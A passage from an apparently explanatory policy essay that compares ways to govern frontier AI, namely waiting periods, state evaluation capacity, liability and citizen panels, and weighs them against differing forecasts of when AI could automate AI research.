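| Speed | Immediate if companies volunteer; a law takes longer | Years to build, then faster decisions | Incentives work daily, but lawsuits take years | Days or weeks, once powers and staff are in place |
| Who decides | Executives or legislators | Mostly officials, under legislators | Customers, investors, insurers and courts | Legislators, with citizens chosen by lot |
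| Cost of a mistake | Delayed benefits and perhaps a lost lead | Mostly wasted public money | Harm that nobody can reverse or pay for | False alarms and possible misuse of power |
| If AI moves faster than expected | Waits help, but short ones gain little | New institutions may not be ready | Courts act too late | Works only if people prepared it in time |
| If AI moves slower than expected | Society gives up benefits for little safety | Much of the capacity sits idle | Companies and courts have time to learn | Trained panels and evaluators have little to do |

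The last two rows matter because forecasts differ so much. In November, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed it down. Previously, the most bullish of them had given even odds of this happening before 2029. METR, in a simpler forecast cited by Fist and colleagues, predicts that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

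If the 2027 forecast is right, a testing team first funded in 2028 will miss the most important decisions, and a waiting period that companies can start immediately will be more useful. If AI takes until 2032, the same team will have years to learn its job, while a long pause beginning now might sacrifice a lot for little safety. A government that doesn't know which forecast to believe has good reason to start hiring now, because it can't make up the lost time later. In the meantime, it can impose short waits and lengthen or drop them as it learns more.

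### Which measures fit together

Slower development and faster oversight complement each other. Suppose a law imposes a 60-day wait on each much stronger model. Evaluators find a danger, and an official acts on it by day 16. A citizens' panel that needs 20 days could vote by day 36, leaving the official 24 days to extend the wait or let it end. Without the wait, the company could already have used the model to help build its successor. The evaluators and the panel matter too, because the 60 days might otherwise pass without anyone outside the company learning anything.

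Building state capacity supplies evaluators and information, but it doesn't settle who should set the limits. Fist and colleagues want careful analysis to determine the thresholds for dangerous research, and Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait. Experts can estimate the danger at each level, and legislators or a citizens' assembly could decide in advance how much danger to accept in return for faster medical research.

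Public oversight can also make markets work better. An insurer could use an evaluator's findings to set premiums, and an engineer choosing between two job offers could compare how the companies treat safety warnings. For this to work, the law must leave liability in place. If following federal rules protected a company from lawsuits, it would have little reason to fix a danger the rules had missed. Amodei opposes such protection and thinks states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

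The permanent ban is the hardest measure to combine with the others. Winter and Bullock want to keep options open and consider an international treaty against frontier AI development bad policy. The temporary pause in the Sanders-Casar bill is easier to reconcile with their approach, since it would end once the new department had working rules. But a president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by never finishing the rules, so Congress would need to set an expiry date and vote on any extension.
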